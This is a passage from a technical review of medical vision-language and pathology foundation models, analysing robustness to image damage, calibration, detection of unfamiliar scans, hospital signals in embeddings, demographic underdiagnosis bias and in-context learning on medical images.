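Cui and colleagues tested five vision-language models, using 500 samples for each task. Their VQA questions came from OmniMedVQA, which Xu and colleagues recommend treating as contaminated. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on damaged ones. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma lost 3.1 points, and Cui and colleagues judged it the most stable of the medical models.

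Raw drops like these favour weak models, because a model near chance has little to lose. As with the missing images, a fairer measure is the share of its above-chance score that a model retains. The chance level needs checking, because Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OmniMedVQA*, gave their questions between two and four options. *GMAI-VL & GMAI-VL-5.5M* (2024) lists the score for random guessing as 28.28% overall, and between 25.00% and 37.49% depending on the type of question. Using the overall figure:

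| Model | Clean | Degraded | Raw drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0% | 30.9% | 36.1 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 44.0% | 6.0 | 72% |

The 500 questions may have had a different mix of types, but even if chance were 25%, the shares would still be far apart, at 14% and 76%. MedGemma's 3.1-point drop is harder to judge. It would be 14% of the above-chance score for a model that started at 50%, but 46% for one that started at 35%. Cui and colleagues report that the general models had higher accuracy on clean images, so MedGemma presumably started below 50%. Its small drop therefore doesn't establish that it was more robust than GPT-4o-mini.

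Refusals could also account for much of Gemini's loss. Cui and colleagues' formula credits only correct answers, so a refusal would normally count as wrong. If Gemini had refused 54% of the questions about damaged images and kept its 67% accuracy on the rest, it would have scored about 30.9%. In Hu and colleagues' original scoring, a program matches each reply to the most similar option, so a refusal would count as something like a random guess.

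There are other reasons to be wary of the 36.1-point drop. Liu and colleagues also drew on OmniMedVQA, and in their test Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 65.4% on damaged images, 2.5 points below its score on clean ones. MedFM-Robust may have used harsher damage, but GPT-4o-mini lost only 6 points under it. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If MedGemma had the smallest drop of the five models, their average drop must be at least 10 points. Yet Cui and colleagues report that the most harmful kinds of damage lowered VQA scores by around 8 points. Perhaps the two results cover different models or levels of severity. Gemini's test needs to be rerun with refusals counted separately.

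### Does fine-tuning make models fragile?

Cui and colleagues also tested visual grounding, in which a model draws a box around a named structure. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the reference box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered, which is an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. The general models scored 0–10% without further training. The medical models did much better after fine-tuning, but damaging the images cut MedGemma's accuracy from 65.4% to 22.3% and MedGemma 1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%.

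The fine-tuning method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W_new = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W is 1,024 by 1,024, B is 1,024 by r and A is r by 1,024. Cui and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32. For a matrix of this size, LoRA would train 32,768 numbers instead of 1,048,576, or about 3%.

They conclude that fine-tuning improves a model at one task but makes it less robust. The grounding results can't establish this because they don't include a version of MedGemma fine-tuned in any other way. Grounding may simply be a more fragile task than VQA, since a slight shift can put a box below the 0.5 threshold.

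The comparison of fine-tuning methods used MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which outline organs or lesions and don't answer questions. Image damage lowered the IoU by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Most of the difference came from SAM-Med2D. Under the general kinds of damage, its IoU fell by an average of 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.025 and 0.021 for MedSAM. LoRA also did worse on clean images. On one endoscopy dataset, SAM-Med2D had an IoU of 0.628 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions may just have learned the task less well, so this is weak evidence about how LoRA affects a vision-language model.

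Degrading the images hardly changed the captions' BLEU score, which fell by less than 0.02. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with a reference. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on broad features that remain visible in the degraded images. But a model that wrote nearly the same caption for every chest X-ray would also have a stable score.

### Flagging an unreadable image

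A model that flags an unreadable scan is safer than one that guesses. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models flag such scans and how accurately they read mildly damaged ones. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays, half of each from healthy people, and added noise, motion or uneven brightness, or cropped or rotated the images. Average accuracy on the original X-rays was 60.4%, and mild damage reduced it by a relative 10.46%, to about 54%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost roughly three-fifths of their small lead over chance.

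BiomedCLIP's results are the simplest to interpret because the model always chooses one of the two labels. Its accuracy on X-rays fell from 76.0% to 46.6% with mild noise. Cheng and colleagues report this as a 38.5% drop, which understates the loss because guessing would score 50%. The share of above-chance accuracy retained is (46.6 − 50)/(76.0 − 50), or −13%, so there is no sign that any of the model's ability survived. Some of the original accuracy may have come from a shortcut. The normal X-rays came from children aged one to five and the COVID-19 X-rays from other public sources, so the noise could have hidden differences unrelated to disease.

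Cheng and colleagues counted the chatbots' refusals and complaints about image quality as wrong answers. On X-rays degraded by motion, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of diseased cases when it had to reply with only a category, but 33.1% when it had to reason step by step. The researchers attribute declines like this to more frequent refusals. Fewer refusals may also explain why uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on brain scans by 8.9%, since some models answered more questions about damaged scans than about the originals.

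When images were severely degraded, the models flagged poor quality in only 19.4% of brain scans, 12.8% of retinal scans and 11.5% of X-rays. The rate depended heavily on the prompt. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of very noisy brain scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt asked only for a category. A hospital that wants short answers could fix part of this by adding "unreadable" to the list of categories. The average rates may slightly understate how well the models detect unusable images, because Cheng and colleagues counted strongly rotated images as ungradable. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet never flagged rotated brain scans, but a doctor can often read a rotated scan by turning it back.

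Cheng and colleagues also used real low-quality eye photographs from a Chinese collection covering 147 hospitals. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower on poor but readable photographs than on good ones, the largest fall of any model, even though it had looked stable in MedFM-Robust. The good and poor photographs showed different eyes, so some of the fall may reflect harder cases. MedGemma was also the best at flagging photographs too poor to read, at 78%.

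Asking a model directly about image quality is not reliable either. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 open models rate images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.58% on average. But one InternVL model raised its ratings by 31.4% when the researchers added specks of noise to mammograms from a calcification dataset. They suggest that the noise resembled real signs of disease.

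Ratings also changed when only the text changed. Saying an image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17.15%, while saying it came from an old device lowered it by 14.7%. The second effect has some basis, since old devices often produce worse images. But a quality check that relies on the hospital's reputation could miss a bad scan from a famous hospital and reject a good one from a small clinic.

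### Confidence when the image gets worse

If a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, a hospital could send the uncertain cases to a doctor. Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 models by asking each question ten times and measuring how consistent the answers were. With pᵢ as the share of answers that chose option i, and K options:

confidence = 1 + (Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

The result is 1 if all ten answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. Liu and colleagues subtracted accuracy from this number and called any positive difference overconfidence. All 40 models were overconfident, and they became more so as the images got worse.

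The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the two numbers are on different scales. If seven of ten answers to a four-option question agree and the other three are split evenly among the remaining options, the confidence is only 0.32. The increase is more informative, since it means the models' answers stayed fairly consistent while accuracy fell. Repeating a question to see whether the answer changes is therefore a poor safeguard against errors caused by a bad image.

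Other studies measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows how much the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary between datasets. On one set of COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP had 95.0% average confidence and 84.4% accuracy. On another X-ray set, it had 79.0% confidence and 49.7% accuracy. MedCLIP, a similar model, was underconfident on the COVID-19 set, with 50.0% confidence and 78.8% accuracy. The reliability of a rule such as "trust answers above 75% confidence" would therefore depend on the model and dataset.

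A common repair is Platt scaling, which uses labelled cases to fit two numbers, a and b, that convert a model's raw score s into a probability of being right:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that simple methods of this kind consistently worked better than prompting a model for its confidence. They can't help when the confidence score never varies. In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a version of MedGemma trained by reinforcement learning gave full confidence on all 1,061 test examples, so its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

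Platt scaling fitted at one hospital may also not work at another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested calibration methods on eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, on familiar data and under domain shift. Its proposed method had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar data, but the benchmark's summary calls it only "competitive" under shift.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A separate program can also screen images before the model answers. How well this works depends on how an image differs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) distinguishes near cases, such as a disease absent from the training data, from far cases, such as a different type of scan. A change of camera when imaging the same part of the body is a covariate shift, which can be the hardest to detect.

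*PROTON* (2026) shows this with FLAIR, a vision-language model for eye images. A standard detector scores an image's familiarity by the highest probability the model gives to any known label. Its AUC was 76.4% for far cases but 42.4% for photographs from ultra-wide-field cameras. Since 50% is chance, the detector tended to rate those photographs as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones. PROTON also measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of earlier images that the model classified confidently. This raised the AUC for the new cameras by 23.9 points to about 66%, which is still too low to rely on. *CLASP* (2026) similarly combines image embeddings with text-matching scores from several layers of the model.

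Detecting a change doesn't reveal whether it harms accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026) showed this in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, using images from the five Camelyon17 hospitals and PathGen-CLIP, a pathology model that had not been trained on those images. They treated the first three hospitals as familiar. All four of their shift measures flagged both remaining hospitals, and two measures were about 25 times their normal level at each. But the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the fifth.

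The model's confidence was a better guide. Its tumour probabilities clustered around 50% at the fourth hospital but stayed well separated at the fifth. A hospital can check for this clustering without labels. However, the evidence comes from only one model and two new hospitals, and the 20 batches that Guan and Zhou drew from each hospital are not 20 independent tests. The method would also fail for a model like the reinforcement-trained MedGemma, whose confidence never changes.

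### Whether simulated damage predicts losses at new hospitals

A simulated artefact changes the image x but not the label y. The patients, the share who are ill and the doctors' labelling standards all stay the same, so the test can't show how a model handles a prevalence shift or a concept shift. The artefact also leaves many shortcuts intact. If most pneumonia X-rays in a collection carry one hospital's metal token, the token will usually still be visible after mild blurring, and a model that relies on it will look robust.

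Simulated damage could still predict the effect of new scanners, but the evidence is mixed and mostly from outside medicine. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites experiments in which the usual simulated corruptions did not predict robustness to natural changes, and finds that some selections of corruptions predict it much better than others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between results on simulated and real corruptions, but the real images were street scenes in conditions such as fog and darkness. Fog degrades a picture much as a simulated filter does, but a new hospital can also bring different patients.

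In the most relevant medical check, Liu and colleagues tested models on 2,000 questions about real degraded images and found almost the same ranking as on simulated ones. This supports using the benchmark to choose the most accurate model for poor images. It is weak evidence that simulated losses in accuracy match real ones, because the models' accuracy differed so much before any degradation. On simulated damage, GPT-5 averaged 64.5% and DeepSeek-VL2 23.2%, while the average loss was 3 points, so GPT-5 would almost certainly stay ahead even if simulated and real losses were unrelated.

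None of these studies directly tested whether a model's drop in performance on artificially damaged images predicts its drop at new hospitals. Such a test would compare the two drops across many models, using hospitals that none of them trained on. Guan and Zhou's results suggest that accurate prediction would be difficult. Their pathology model's performance dropped sharply at one hospital and not at the other, although the images from both looked very different from its training images.

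## What medical foundation models record about hospitals and patient groups

Accuracy scores alone can't explain why Guan and Zhou's pathology model did much worse at one new hospital than at the other. Other researchers have examined embeddings directly to find out what a foundation model records about an image besides the disease.

One method is a probe. The researcher freezes the foundation model, computes an embedding z for each image and trains a simple classifier to name the hospital from z alone. Logistic regression is a common choice, with a list of weights w and a constant b for each hospital:

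p(hospital h | z) = exp(w_h · z + b_h) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · z + b_j)

If a probe (a simple classifier trained on the embeddings) predicts the hospital of new images far more accurately than chance, the embeddings contain that information. Another method is to find the images whose embeddings lie closest to a given image's and check whether they share its disease or its hospital. A probe can succeed on a faint signal because it can ignore the rest of the embedding, whereas nearest neighbours show which signals are strong enough to determine which images lie close together.

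### Ten pathology models

De Jong and colleagues applied both methods to 2,000 tissue patches from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch i, they took the k = 50 nearest neighbours j and compared cancer types y and centres c:

Robustness Index = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index is therefore the number of neighbours with the same cancer divided by the number from the same centre.

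Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1 on the index, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Logistic regression identified the centre correctly for about 93% to 99% of patches, while always guessing the most common centre would be right at most 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 95.7% for a shorter version of Virchow2's embedding, so an index above 1 doesn't mean that the hospital signal is absent.

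A score of 1 is not a natural pass mark either, because an embedding that scattered the patches at random would also score about 1 on these data. Each patch has roughly as many others with the same cancer type as from the same centre. Neighbours that share both count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls every score towards 1.

The pattern of errors is more worrying than the index. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours that led to a wrong answer. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

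Phikon-v2 also had the highest logistic-regression accuracy for cancer type, 83.0%, and for the centre, 99.3%. De Jong and colleagues suspect that hospital features contribute to such cancer-type scores. If so, the scores may not carry over to a new hospital.

### PathoROB and the robustness margin

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. The benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part. The team tested 20 models and could identify the source hospital from their embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

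PathoROB has its own version of the Robustness Index, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out as

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours from another hospital with the same disease, and OS is the number from the same hospital with another disease. Neighbours that share both disease and hospital, or neither, don't count. The score runs from 0 to 1, so it isn't comparable with de Jong and colleagues' figures.

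Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with training data size. BIFOLD adds that the best results came from larger models with more diverse data and from models trained on both images and text. Larger datasets are often more diverse, so the correlation doesn't show that adding slides from the same few hospitals would help.

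Grisi and colleagues found a flaw in the index. It skips any patch with no SO or OS neighbours nearby, and on images from the Camelyon collections it used only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model. Models were therefore competing on different images. Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it finds five neighbours of each kind, then compares the average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

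A positive margin means that the same disease from another hospital is closer than another disease from the same hospital. At a margin of 0.20, the OS neighbours are 1.5 times as far away. These are some of the Camelyon results:

| Model | Hospital identified | Tumour or normal identified | Median margin | Patches with margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
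| CONCH | 95.4% | 97.1% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 98.2% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 95.4% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 97.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (general) | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Even in the best models, the hospital outweighed the disease for a minority of patches. Hibou-L and CONCH separated tumour from normal tissue equally well, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference between them.

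The embeddings of DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary photographs, revealed the hospital slightly less reliably than those of any of the 20 pathology models, but they were also the worst at revealing tumour. Its median margin was about average. Training on tissue seems to strengthen both signals, and whether that helps with a new hospital depends on which it strengthens more. DINOv2-B has no text component, so these results don't directly apply to general vision-language models. CONCH learns from images and text, which fits BIFOLD's observation, but MUSK, another pathology model trained on both, had a median margin of only 0.04.

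### How a hospital signal becomes a missed tumour

Suppose a laboratory trains a classifier on 1,000 tumour slides and 1,000 normal slides. Hospital A supplied 80% of the tumour slides and 20% of the normal ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. Knowing only that a slide came from A, the odds of tumour are already

P(A | tumour) / P(A | normal) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

For a slide from B, the odds are 1/4. If the hospital is otherwise unrelated to how the tissue looks, the most accurate classifier for these data multiplies the odds from the tissue by 4 for slides from A and by 1/4 for slides from B.

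Suppose half the slides are clear, with tissue that points to the right diagnosis 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), and half are hard, with tissue that does so 75% of the time (3 to 1). When the tissue and the hospital point to different diagnoses, the odds favour the tissue's diagnosis by 19/4 on clear slides, so the classifier follows the tissue. On hard slides those odds are only 3/4, so it follows the hospital, calling every hard slide from A a tumour and every hard slide from B normal.

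The laboratory then sends the classifier to hospital C, where half the slides contain tumour and the staining resembles B's:

| | Using tissue only | Using tissue and hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new slides from A and B, same mix | 85% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy at C | 85% | 72.5% |
| Share of tumours found at C | 85% | 47.5% |

A developer who compared the two classifiers on slides from A and B would choose the worse one. Patients at B would already be harmed, because the classifier finds only 47.5% of the tumours there too, but the pooled score does not show this.

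With a stronger link between hospital and diagnosis, the classifier gets even clear slides wrong. If hospital A had supplied 99% of the tumour slides and 1% of the normal ones, the factor would be 99, which would outweigh odds of 19 to 1. BIFOLD describes a real case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

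A direct test by Grisi and colleagues partly answers the objection that recording a signal is not the same as using it. Following a procedure from PathoROB, they kept the embeddings fixed and repeatedly trained simple classifiers on them, raising the link between hospital and disease in the training data from none to complete. Accuracy fell as the link grew. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals that supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 elsewhere.

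They also tested four models that embed whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two centres. Averaged over the range of links between hospital and label, above-chance accuracy at those centres fell by 6.5% for MOOZY and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. Only the link had changed, so this is good evidence that classifiers use the hospital signal when it predicts the label. How much they do so in practice depends on how imbalanced the real training data are, and Zech and colleagues' pneumonia X-rays show that large imbalances occur.

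### Signals from individual slides

Tests that rely on hospital labels may miss signals specific to individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient, to test whether seven models could separate benign tissue from the Gleason patterns, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored. Because all nine slides came from Radboud, a Dutch hospital, the benchmark measures the signature of individual slides rather than of hospitals.

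Classifiers correctly identified the source slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy for tissue type was 71.5% to 79.6% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, and 47.2% to 59.7% when the test patches came from a slide not used in training.

Roughly nine points of this gap could come from differences in the mix of tissue rather than from slide signatures. Based on the patch counts for each slide, a classifier that always gave a slide's most common answer would average about 55% within slides, while one that always answered "pattern 4" would average about 46% across slides. More seriously, four of the seven models, including Virchow2, were within two points of that 46% on new slides, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how robust their grading is.

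A stronger signature did not always mean worse performance elsewhere. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the most recognisable slides, at 90.3%, and the best accuracy on new slides. Slides may be recognisable partly because patients' tissue really differs, and nine slides are too few to separate this effect from staining.

### Correcting the hospital signal

Stain normalisation changes a slide's colours to match a reference slide before the model sees it. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead of the image, for instance by subtracting each hospital's average embedding. Ebbert and Della Corte report that Kömen and colleagues combined both methods and still found losses across medical centres. BIFOLD says these methods reduce the risk substantially but not completely, and notes that they do not require retraining the foundation model.

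The earlier example shows why subtraction can be awkward. Suppose tumour shifts an embedding by t and hospital A's staining shifts it by h. Since 80% of A's slides contain tumour and 20% of B's do, the hospital averages are 0.8t + h and 0.2t. Subtracting them gives:

| Slide | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour from A | t + h | 0.2t |
| Normal from A | h | −0.8t |
| Tumour from B | t | 0.8t |
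| Normal from B | 0 | −0.2t |

The correction removes the staining shift h, but also part of the disease signal. A tumour slide from A is now only 0.4t from a normal slide from B, so a little noise is more likely to cause one to be mistaken for the other. Computing each hospital's average from the same proportion of tumour slides would avoid this, but it requires labels from every hospital. De Jong and colleagues argue more generally that because hospitals treat different patients, the embedding directions that represent the hospital probably overlap with those that represent disease, and it may be impossible to remove one without damaging the other.

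Retraining the foundation model itself has raised the index further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues from the company Waiv improved all ten models they tried, raising the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon part, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.70, although none of those hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. The older Phikon reached only 0.24. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366, bringing the improved models to near 0.9.

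Filiot and colleagues found no trade-off with performance. This holds on average, though four of the ten models lost up to about a point in one test of simple classifiers. It is less certain whether a higher index means fewer wrong diagnoses at new hospitals. Grisi and colleagues' correlations make this likely, but their study compared different models and did not test the same model before and after a correction.

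### Chest X-rays from different institutions

The evidence from radiology is more limited. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained small image encoders together with a clinical text model on PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection. They then tested the encoders on images from OpenI, and simple probes could recover an image's location in OpenI's folder structure from its embedding. Methods for removing this information also made the models less useful, and the method that removed the most information reduced usefulness the most.

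OpenI has no verified hospital labels, so Bouaziz and colleagues call its folders "source proxies" and don't claim that the models identified hospitals. They had only one collection for training on images with text and only one for external testing. They don't claim statistical significance for their main comparison of X-ray classifiers because records of repeated runs were missing. Their encoders were much smaller than the foundation models that hospitals might buy. The study supports the modest conclusion that X-ray embeddings can retain information about an image's origin.

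Two larger comparisons make the concern more credible. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* compared the nearest neighbours of chest X-rays in 18 public models, including general ones such as CLIP. The models' agreement depended more on the source dataset and the direction of the X-ray than on the medical findings. When two radiologists judged which of two X-rays was clinically closer to a third, no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

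*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) measured errors instead of embeddings. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent missed between 8% and 44% of cases, depending on the finding. On PadChest, it missed every case for five of the six findings and 89% of cases for the sixth. MedGemma never reported a finding as present in 21,862 judgments on PadChest. A failure this complete might come from image preparation or labelling as well as from what the models learned, so it doesn't prove that a recorded hospital signal caused the errors.

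### Missed diagnoses by sex, race and age

A model can also perform differently for different groups of patients within one hospital. The standard measure is underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines as falsely calling a patient healthy. The study found that X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed female, young, Black and low-income patients more often.

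Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, looked for the same problem in CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on MIMIC-CXR X-rays and their reports. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected several conditions about as well as radiologists or better. But its missed diagnoses differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, with the largest gap between white men and Black women.

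Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these differences. 666 images can't provide nearly that much certainty, and they probably treated 1,000 random resamplings of the images as separate data in the test. Some groups must include few ill patients.

Results from the larger collections are more convincing. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero called ill women aged 18 to 40 healthy at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than ill women over 80. On PadChest, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The share of cases it missed differed by more than five percentage points between women and men for 31 of these findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45.

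Groups with more missed diagnoses tended to have fewer false alarms, which suggests that some of the gap comes from using one cut-off for everybody. Young patients are less often ill, so a model may give them lower disease scores, and a cut-off that suits the whole population will then miss more of their disease. Separate cut-offs could even out the rates of missed diagnoses, but they would cause more false alarms among the young and would not make the model better at telling diseased X-rays from healthy ones in that group.

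A small gap between patient groups at one hospital may not stay small at another. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier of similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps than the classifier on MIMIC-CXR, the source of its training data, but generally larger ones on the other four datasets.

These findings don't extend to every model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested newer models such as MedGemma on NIH images and found no significant differences by sex or age after correcting for multiple comparisons. It did not examine race, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a gap.

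### Do models use what they record about patients?

Yang and colleagues trained probes on CheXzero's embeddings using 480 X-rays. The AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists who viewed the same X-rays were good at judging sex, much worse at judging age and barely better than chance at judging race. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the embeddings might lead to the missed diagnoses, but finding both in the same model doesn't establish that one causes the other.

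Even a successful probe can be misleading about what an embedding contains. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a probe of MedGemma detected pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with an AUC of 0.819. The AUC fell to 0.631 when the positive cases were limited to 92 X-rays with no visible chest drain. Doctors insert these drains to treat pneumothorax, so much of the probe's apparent ability to detect the disease probably came from detecting the drains.

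A better test is to change the demographic information and see whether the diagnosis changes. Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to CheXzero's prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and for calling a patient healthy, but not for pneumonia.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The experiment shows that stating a patient's race or sex can affect the diagnosis, but it does not show whether the models use demographic information they could infer from an image.

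In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested the effect of removing demographic information from image embeddings. They used CheXpert images from 15,000 patients and three encoders, including the general model DINOv2. To remove the information, they applied LEACE, which alters embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover chosen attributes from the data LEACE was fitted on. After they erased sex, race and age together and trained new diagnostic classifiers, the age gaps in underdiagnosis shrank.

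This is the most direct evidence that X-ray classifiers use demographic signals, at least for age. It isn't conclusive, because age is related to disease, so erasing age information may also remove some information about disease. A more flexible classifier might also recover demographic information that a linear one can't. Erasure didn't reduce a separate privacy risk, since an attacker could tell about as well as before whether a patient's images had been in a classifier's training data.

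## Experiments in adapting general models to medicine

Erasing information from embeddings fixes one fault at a time. Developers who want a general model to read medical images better overall have three main options, which differ in how much of the model they change.

The least intensive way to adapt a general model to medicine is in-context learning, which puts labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It works with both closed chatbots and open models, but every question needs the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled images for a particular task. The developer can fit a simple classifier to frozen embeddings, use LoRA to add small corrections to the weights, or update every weight. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review of these methods, cites domain shift as the reason general models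 often need fine-tuning. The most intensive method is continued training on a broad collection of medical images and text, which Google used to turn Gemma into MedGemma.

### Examples in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues ran the main early test of in-context learning under distribution shift in 2024. They used Gemini and the four medical datasets on which general models had done so poorly zero-shot. The examples came from different sources than the test image, so a Camelyon17 patch from one hospital arrived with a labelled patch from another. This is Gemini's accuracy with no example and with one, depending on how they chose it:

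| Choice of example | Camelyon17 | HAM10000 | COVID | NIH-Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.2% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 13.3% |
| Random | 53.9% | 25.7% | 44.5% | 9.0% |
| Most similar, ordinary CLIP encoder | 59.9% | 28.7% | 51.7% | 10.4% |
| Most similar, specially trained encoder | 62.8% | 40.9% | 54.2% | 13.4% |

A random example lowered accuracy on three datasets and made almost no difference on the fourth. Choosing a similar-looking example helped only on Camelyon17. The specially trained encoder added more than eight points on two datasets but almost nothing on NIH-Chest.

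The averages hide large changes within datasets. On one source of COVID X-rays, the trained encoder's example cut Gemini's accuracy from 62.2% to 39.9%, while on the other it raised accuracy from 44.2% to 67.1%. On one of the four HAM10000 sources, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.2%. The sources may contain different mixes of diagnoses, in which case an example from one could push the model towards the wrong answer on another.

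Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 examples with each of 77 patches from one hospital. For 73 patches, at least one example led to the right answer, and they take this as a sign that choosing examples better could add about 40 points. But coin tosses would almost certainly give the right answer at least once in 50 attempts, so the experiment mainly shows that Gemini's answers were unstable.

### How the trained encoder chooses

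The selection method has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP image encoder on labelled images from the source hospitals.
2. Use it to compute an embedding for the new image and for every source image.
3. Pick the source images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the new one.
4. Put those images and their labels in the prompt, and ask for the class of the next image.

The training in step 1 uses two losses. The first, L_cls, is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong diagnosis. The second is

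L_CCI = −average of log [ exp(z · z⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(z · zₖ/τ) ]

Here z is an image's embedding, z⁺ is the embedding of an image with the same diagnosis, possibly from another hospital, and the zₖ belong to images with a different diagnosis. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when a tumour patch moves closer to other hospitals' tumour patches and away from normal ones. This is meant to stop staining or scanner differences from deciding which images count as similar. The encoder minimises

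L_total = L_cls + λ × L_CCI

and Zhou and colleagues set both τ and λ to 1.

Most of the benefit on HAM10000 came from ordinary classification training. In a separate run, the classification loss L_cls alone raised accuracy from 29.8% to 38.9%, and adding L_CCI raised it to 41.6%. On Camelyon17, the two losses together improved on plain similarity search by only 1.9 points, too small a gain to be sure of with 450 images. DINO, an off-the-shelf encoder with no medical training, scored 63.7% there, about the same as the trained CLIP encoder's 63.9%.

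### What seven examples added

With seven examples, the trained encoder raised Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 by 34.2 points, to about 88%, and on HAM10000 by 16.9 points, to about 50%. On NIH-Chest and COVID, using one to seven examples improved on the zero-shot score by about a point at most.

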